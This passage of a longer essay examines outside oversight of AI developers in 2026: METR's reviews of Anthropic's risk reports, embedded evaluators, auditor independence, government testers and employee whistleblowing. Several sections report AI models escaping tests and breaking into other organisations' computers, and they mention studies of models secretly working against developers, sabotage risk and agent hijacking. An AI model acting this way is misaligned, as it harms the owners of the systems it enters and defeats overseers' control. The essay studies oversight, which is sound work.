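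In the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". It believed AI had become a key cause of the faster progress, but that other factors had caused the speed-up in 2025.

METR published two papers on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR had read both the public August report and a private version. Zinner reports that METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

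That number is less than two, so Anthropic's public statement was literally true, but readers couldn't tell from "less than a factor of 2" whether the company was far below its threshold or almost at it. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned toward thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. METR disagreed with the company mainly about how close the call had been and how clearly Anthropic had told the public.

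Anthropic itself had invited METR to do this work. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. The trust is due to elect most of Anthropic's board, so a request from it would have taken the decision on outside review away from the managers who wrote the report.

### Estimating the acceleration

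For its other November paper, METR examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reproduces the paper in German. They received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys and forecasts. They also interviewed about 15 employees on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

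The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because that range includes two, the index alone cannot establish whether the pace had doubled.

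Taking all its evidence together, the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. This second range is wider because it covers doubts about what the index measures as well as statistical error.

According to thezvi, adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in a recent Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Outsiders who could test only public models would have missed the most recent part of the trend.

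METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, not 80 per cent of all progress. If Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gained 20, AI would be responsible for about 8 of the extra 10. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

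One published reason for crediting AI is that the index began to rise faster around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Employees also gave METR examples of faster work, and in informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR called such answers hard to interpret, and its own 2025 trial suggests the same. In May it had criticised Anthropic for making a staff survey its main evidence, whereas here it used polls alongside measurements of the models. But the public can't see most of the other evidence, so it can't tell how much the polls mattered.

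METR said its estimate could be too high if it had overlooked causes other than AI, if Anthropic's earlier progress had been unusually slow, or if the index gave too much weight to tasks whose answers are easy to check. The estimate could be too low if growth had risen again very recently, or if the index lagged behind what the models could do in practice. METR saw no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would prevent further acceleration within a year. But it had changed its mind about these limits several times as new information arrived, and it warned that it might have missed some.

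### What the redactions left out

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. (A separate agreement from October, for METR staff working inside the company, allows only limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.)

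Anthropic's redactions made it harder for readers to judge an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord. According to Rodriguez, Ord argued that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he estimated the acceleration at only about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted.

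Shlegeris's reply is reasonable, but neither Ord nor anyone else outside the two organisations can test it against the full report. METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks and with some models left out, and nearly every version still gave a figure of about two. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected public data to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it. These checks make a simple error in the benchmark analysis less likely, but the evidence on causes remains redacted.

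The full evidence might not have settled the argument. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic had redacted could be read in several plausible ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Outside experts might have read it differently, which is a good reason for them to see it. METR said the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

### Anthropic's replies

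Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, responded the day METR published. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that METR had formed its conclusions independently and that many of them matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to measure.

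McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible and would justify removing the same passages, so readers cannot tell from the redactions which one mattered more. He also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress, including its position on the threshold.

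Anthropic first announced its position on the threshold in documents for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and American companies must first disclose the main risks to their business. On 2 November, Zinner reports, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

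The day before, Anthropic had written in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card that it did not think that model met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because, under the policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic either observes a doubling or expects one. Including expected doublings is sensible, since benchmark scores can show that research has sped up only after the research has happened. But it also makes the finding harder to check, because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and it had redacted forecasts for future models from METR's paper.

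By 12 November, Zinner had found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The fuller analysis McCandlish had promised had not appeared there either.

Anthropic took other measures that month. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps by Anthropic. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety first.

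### How the reviews compare with the tubes and Team B

METR's position in May resembles that of the Energy Department, which rejected the aluminium tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. METR had better reasons for agreeing with Anthropic, including its own tests of the model. But both cases show that a reviewer's agreement with a conclusion is a poor guide to the quality of the original assessors' evidence. METR rated the quality of Anthropic's reasoning separately from its own agreement with each claim, whereas the Iraq estimate had no similar rating.

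METR could also explain more of its reasoning in May than in November. It could make its November conclusions public but could not share most of its reasons with anyone outside the two organisations. The Energy Department's technical reasons, by comparison, were available to officials with the right clearance, and congressional committees could read the classified estimate. Thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the information. Legislators could then check the reasoning without the details reaching Anthropic's competitors, if they kept the report secret.

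Like Team B, METR used the assessor's evidence to reach a separate judgement. But METR's question, unlike Team B's, could have been answered either way, and according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. Its finding is therefore more persuasive than one from people who had argued for it beforehand.

METR's weakness was that it depended on the organisation it was reviewing. Anthropic invited it, decided what data to share and removed evidence from the public version. A developer could use those powers to favour lenient reviewers. Anthropic does not appear to have done so, since it invited METR back after harsh criticism and gave it more access.

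### What can be said about motive

Three faults that METR found in Anthropic's published claims all made the danger look smaller. The company counted a missing answer as a "no", left out a word that would have weakened the survey result, and understated the acceleration. If honest mistakes were equally likely to fall in either direction, all three would favour the company one time in eight. That is mildly suspicious, but three is a small sample, and a safety reviewer is more likely to notice unjustified reassurance than unjustified alarm.

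The survey's design looks more like the result of haste or inexperience than a deliberate effort to clear the model. An organisation trying to produce reassuring evidence would have offered "very unlikely" as an answer, because many employees might have chosen it. Leaving it out weakened Anthropic's own case. Anthropic had also disclosed in the model's system card that five people first gave other answers. The selective follow-up is better evidence of bias, since Anthropic checked the unwelcome answers harder than the welcome ones, but the people responsible may have believed they were only correcting misunderstandings.

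METR could test Anthropic's reasoning and compare private figures with public statements, so its reviews give good evidence that Anthropic presented its findings too favourably. They give much weaker evidence that commercial interest was the reason. METR could not observe what the same employees would have written at a company with nothing to sell, and it did not see the full follow-up conversations, which might have shown whether anyone felt pressured.

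The share sale makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic stood to gain more from overstating or understating the acceleration. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that in the 10 November amendment Anthropic set a price range worth up to $64.4 billion for the company and its selling shareholders. Buyers might be alarmed that the company had met a safety threshold or attracted by its doubled pace of research. Investors can also sue if a prospectus omits an important fact, so Anthropic had a new reason not to understate the acceleration. By then it had also seen METR's full report, which may have influenced the decision. The public record does not show which of these considerations led Anthropic to declare the threshold met.

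METR has interests that could affect its reviews. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for reviews, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them, which it could lose if its reviews were too harsh. A group founded to study dangerous AI may also gain attention and donors from an alarming result. Neither interest explains both reviews well, since METR criticised a company it depended on for access and twice agreed with that company that the risk was low.

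## September to December 2026: evaluators inside the companies

In the last months of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators from outside organisations work in their offices and use their internal systems. Both chief executives had promised this in September, after their companies' models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. No law required it, so each company chose its evaluators and negotiated what they could see and publish. By early December, Anthropic had given one organisation much wider access than OpenAI had promised to any of its four.

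### The September pledges

Until 2026 outside testers mostly examined models remotely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as testing a version of the model through a remote connection, which reveals little about how a developer controls the AI agents its own staff use. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because those early projects were informal pilots or research collaborations and provided no meaningful oversight.

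In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to a continuing arrangement. He said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment by giving evaluators "employee-like access".

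Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles included time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for security flaws, which attackers could exploit if evaluators published them at once. There is less reason to delay a finding that a developer's risk assessment is weak, particularly if the developer is about to release the model.

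### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Each developer selects its own evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) requires Anthropic's evaluators to be experts in testing advanced models and to be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially.

Anthropic's first choice fits that rule poorly. In September it named the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture therefore earns money by helping businesses adopt the models it is supposed to judge. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that neither company's press release mentioned the possible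 conflict. Accenture might keep the two kinds of work apart, but a harsh report could still hurt its sales.

Evaluators set out minimum conditions for their work in an open letter in September. They argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses. They also asked for broad access, control of their findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

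Avoiding payment removes only some conflicts of interest. METR takes no fees, but it relies on developers for access and, NPR reports, shares a research centre with some of their staff. Some METR staff and collaborators on one project disclosed close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. According to Clubic, a French technology site, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt METR's independence from Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. That objection resembles the complaint about Team B, whose organisers chose members for their known views. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence of its independence.

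Two other candidates also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face, which has a motive to be strict, at least with OpenAI, because OpenAI's models broke into the company. But Hugging Face has sold itself to the chip maker Nvidia, which announced in 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. With Nvidia as its parent, Hugging Face would be unlikely to satisfy Anthropic's rule on shareholding.

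OpenAI's choices include Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That work may make models safer even if the public doesn't learn from it whether they are safe.

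Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted legislation on independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, added that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. A ban on all ties might leave nobody qualified to do the work.

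### A trial of auditors' pay in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factory pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial in Gujarat, India. Certain plants there had to submit yearly pollution audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing the client.

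The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the old system. For the other, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

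Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but back-checks put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. The same auditors behaved differently under the two systems, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

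The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely emissions varied. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The audits mattered to them because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure.

The trial is stronger evidence than anything in the history of weapons intelligence, where nobody could rerun an estimate under different incentives. It shows that an assessor's dependence on the assessed party can corrupt even simple measurements, and that rules can fix much of the problem. But the economists changed several things at once, so the trial does not show how much each change would achieve alone, and a central fund without back-checks might do much less.

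The scheme would be difficult to apply to AI. A second team can remeasure a chimney's smoke and compare the result with a legal limit. It can also repeat many tests of an AI model, but the final finding often rests on judgement, and honest experts may disagree. Back-checks would work best on test scores and on factual claims, such as how many employees gave a certain answer in a survey.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors who can do the same work. Gujarat had many firms that could sample smoke or water, but only a handful of organisations may be able to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A lottery among three organisations would still stop the developer from picking the most lenient one. But new evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems, and a developer that fears leaks will not want to let in a different organisation every year.

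Who pays the evaluator also matters less here than it did in Gujarat. A central fund would do little to make METR more independent, because METR already refuses fees and a developer could still shut it out. To remove that threat, a law would have to give the assigned evaluator a right of entry. A central fund would matter more for Accenture and for small organisations that cannot live on donations. Clubic reports that Anthropic itself thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work.

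### What the evaluators may see

Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* compares their access to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic worries that the designs could leak, since evaluators may also work for its rivals. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on similar risks.

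OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. That week California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table compares the agreements.

| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Broad assessment of risks, incidents and practices | Six people with near-employee access |
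| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited to a narrowly defined inquiry |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against the developer's intentions | Six people for four months; selected models, records and staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | Samples of models and records from that run |
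| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a few models and selected tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | "Deep access", not defined in detail |

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company presents these as pilots. They fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's inquiry would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

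Access to staff is particularly restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator had access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees, that no industry standard yet existed, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

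A list of approved contacts protects trade secrets, but an evaluator who can interview only the people on it could miss a warning like the CIA officers' doubts about the informant Curveball. Worried employees, the people an evaluator most needs to hear from, might not come forward if the company had to know first.

METR and Redwood Research had already worked under tight limits at OpenAI during their unpaid investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI first planned to give them two days on site, but they eventually had six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, according to Charnock and colleagues. Because there was so much material, they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered the agents far less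 reliable than human researchers.

The episode offers evidence both for and against voluntary access. OpenAI extended the inquiry when the researchers asked for more, and they praised the access they eventually received. But they knew enough to notice that records were missing. Less experienced evaluators might have stopped after analysing the first set of transcripts.

Evaluators who test models before release often have little time as well. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, agreed to spend five business days testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but received only four. NPR reports that it reduced the scope of its work. By the evaluators' own standard, an independent assessment often needs at least 20 business days. Rushed testers are likely to underestimate what a model can do, so a short deadline favours the developer even if everyone is honest.

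### Who controls what they publish

In October, less than a month after the September pledges, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators as they worked and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

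Both companies disputed the account. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential passages, not to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic said that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. One of the sources said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had softened by 8 October.

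Under the terms of 15 October, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. These terms are more generous to METR than those for its heavily redacted November paper on the speed of Anthropic's research.

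METR has the right to say publicly that a redaction is excessive, which, like a dissenting footnote in an intelligence estimate, tells readers that a disagreement exists. But Sherman Kent's dissenters could also explain their reasons to anyone cleared to read the estimate, while METR cannot give the facts that would prove its objection.

Other evaluators must earn this freedom. Anthropic has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first, such as SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Only METR is in the third. Anthropic says it will consider promoting SecureBio after SecureBio reviews the August risk report. Checking that a new evaluator can keep secrets before showing it more is sensible, but SecureBio is writing that review before Anthropic has decided whether to promote it, so it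 has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against mistakes and gossip, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's account out of the report. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how that affects its conclusions.

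Transluce controls the text of its own report, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap matters because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Transluce will give an unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes to that committee. It will publish a list of the access requests that OpenAI granted and refused, which makes quiet obstruction harder.

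An earlier agreement at OpenAI allowed even less disclosure. METR and Redwood tested the company's monitoring system in July and August and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI. They published only a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future, and the November agreements provide some.

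A contract cannot prevent evaluators from censoring themselves. METR and Redwood said they changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also disclosed that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Few assessors have described this kind of influence so openly. It matches Paul Pillar's account of analysts who anticipate what their readers want. METR and Redwood had a public-spirited reason for their caution, since they wanted investigations to continue, but it still favoured the company they were investigating.

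### What the standards ask for and what the law requires

Evaluators and researchers have proposed better terms. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for a single evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these conditions. The evaluator should be able to ask the model open-ended questions, ideally examine its internal workings, and have enough time and computing power. It should also control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. SecureBio's disclosure about its four days shows what the standard can achieve, since SecureBio could not obtain more time but did tell readers that the time was short.

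*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to examine a whole company as well as its models. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but no one yet knows how to do this. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

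To protect auditors' independence, they would require disclosure of financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and make people wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also call for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that inspects the accountants of listed companies. Evaluators, who now mainly risk losing access if they are too harsh, would then also risk losing accreditation if they are too lenient.

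For embedded work, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A developer would have to grant any request for information unless it gave the evaluator a specific reason for refusing, and it would publish a plan for acting on the findings. In OpenAI's pilots, by contrast, evaluators get only what the company has agreed to show them. Several people who wrote these proposals work for organisations that conduct evaluations and might gain from mandatory audits, though these organisations could equally lose work to new competitors or stricter rules.

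Very little of this is compulsory. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but according to Reuters it does not specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI said its pilots support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but sees the pilots as a retreat from Altman's earlier pledge, which went much further than the accord.

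Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. This is largely compatible with NPR's report in the autumn that no law required third-party evaluations, because the auditor checks whether a company follows the rules, including its published framework, and need not test the models. The company also hires the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system.

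California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for a public state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct. A register could help identify bad auditors, but it does not require developers to admit auditors.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model. These experts would not depend on the developer for their selection or access. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission is not required to evaluate models, and may do so only when it lacks the information it needs or is investigating a serious risk.

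The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also requires companies that sign it to have independent evaluators test their most capable ones. Companies that search for qualified evaluators and find none are exempt from this requirement, which could matter in such a small field.

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside large banks because outsiders cannot see the risks building up, but it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a regulator chooses bank examiners and the law gives them access. A bank cannot replace them with a firm that also sells the bank's products.

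### Whether government testers are more independent

Government testers do not sell AI models or need developers' fees. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI has voluntary agreements with both. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were harmless, but by combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks an AI agent, they could take over the computer the agent was using in about half of their attempts.

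This shows skill and persistence, which a four-day deadline might not have allowed. It is weaker evidence of independence, because OpenAI wanted to find such flaws and chose to publicise the work. CAISI also relied on OpenAI for early access. Under a voluntary agreement, a government tester that annoys a developer can lose access to the next unreleased model, as METR can.

Political pressure comes from the ministers above these bodies. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He also told the office to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The office is therefore supposed to find dangers in American models and also protect the companies that make them.

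CAISI's report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how hard the effects are to detect. In autumn 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than American ones, and Lutnick promoted the result as proof of American leadership. CAISI had tested American models alongside the Chinese ones, and its findings may well be right. But they were also what its department wanted to hear, so they are weak evidence of how CAISI would handle an unwelcome finding. A finding that an American company's flagship model was too dangerous to release would be a much better test.

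Britain's institute has a similar but milder problem. It belongs to the government department that promotes the country's AI industry. In 2025 that department signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using their technology in public services and, in OpenAI's case, on investment in Britain. That February the government also changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and narrowed its focus to threats such as crime and weapons. A government may set such priorities openly, but risks outside them will get less attention, regardless of the evidence for them.

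Government testers therefore do not need to sell a model or win a contract, but they are not free of commercial interests, because their governments want investment and national champions. CAISI's staff also lack some protections that intelligence analysts have. The duties of objectivity that Congress imposed after Iraq apply to intelligence agencies, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Officials who stood by an unwelcome assessment of Venezuela lost their posts in 2025 even though those duties were in force.

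Testers in several countries could check one another, since their governments have different interests. British estimates of the Soviet ICBM programme, for instance, were more accurate than American ones. An international network of AI institutes has published three joint testing exercises. But Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute prepared data in one exercise and designed tasks in a later one, but there is no record that it ran a model. A member with only those roles can question a test's design or the interpretation of its results, but it cannot repeat the test to check the leaders' findings.

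## 2024 to 2026: dissent by employees of AI developers

Employees who test AI models can report safety concerns to their managers, to the company's board and, under some laws, to the government. An intelligence agency can record its disagreement in a National Intelligence Estimate, but these employees have no established right to record theirs beside the company's published finding. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to give up either their shares or their freedom to criticise the company. In October 2026, it dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them say OpenAI told them they were dismissed for their contact with outside safety groups. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information.

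### The exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as its models approached human abilities. OpenAI asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused, which put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The agreement gave him a financial incentive not to criticize OpenAI even after he had left. OpenAI backed down when the press reported the terms.

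Other staff made their disagreements public only when they resigned. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable future systems, had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time". When he left in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports. OpenAI thus lost Leike's expertise when the public learned of his objection, whereas an intelligence agency that dissents from an estimate stays to argue about the next one.

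In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". As Sayidali and colleagues recount, they objected to confidentiality agreements that "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared did not involve illegal acts. The signatories asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with their company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

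### Reporting channels inside the companies

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches to the executive in charge of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerned that executive. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets any employee raise concerns about breaches of the framework or how the company carries it out. OpenAI promises to investigate and to correct any breach it confirms. Staff can also ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

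These procedures mainly guarantee an investigation. They are more useful to an employee who thinks the company skipped a required test than to one who thinks it ran every test and drew the wrong conclusion. Many disputes over AI findings have been about the conclusions drawn, including METR's disagreement with Anthropic's staff survey.

Anthropic came closer to a recorded dissent in 2025, when it published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, reviewed the report, and Anthropic published the review beside it. Readers could therefore compare the two. But publishing this review did not oblige Anthropic to publish later ones, and the reviewers were Anthropic employees.

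A warning can reach senior people and still have no effect. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter by House Democrats that cites the New York Times (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from one of the same Democrats.

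OpenAI later ran its new monitoring system on records of the break-in, and the system flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. Because OpenAI built the system after it knew what had happened, this test probably overstates how well the system would have worked at the time. Still, the result suggests that the employees had identified a weakness the company could have reduced. In an NIE, a dissenting agency's warning would have been recorded before the event.

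### The dismissals of October 2026

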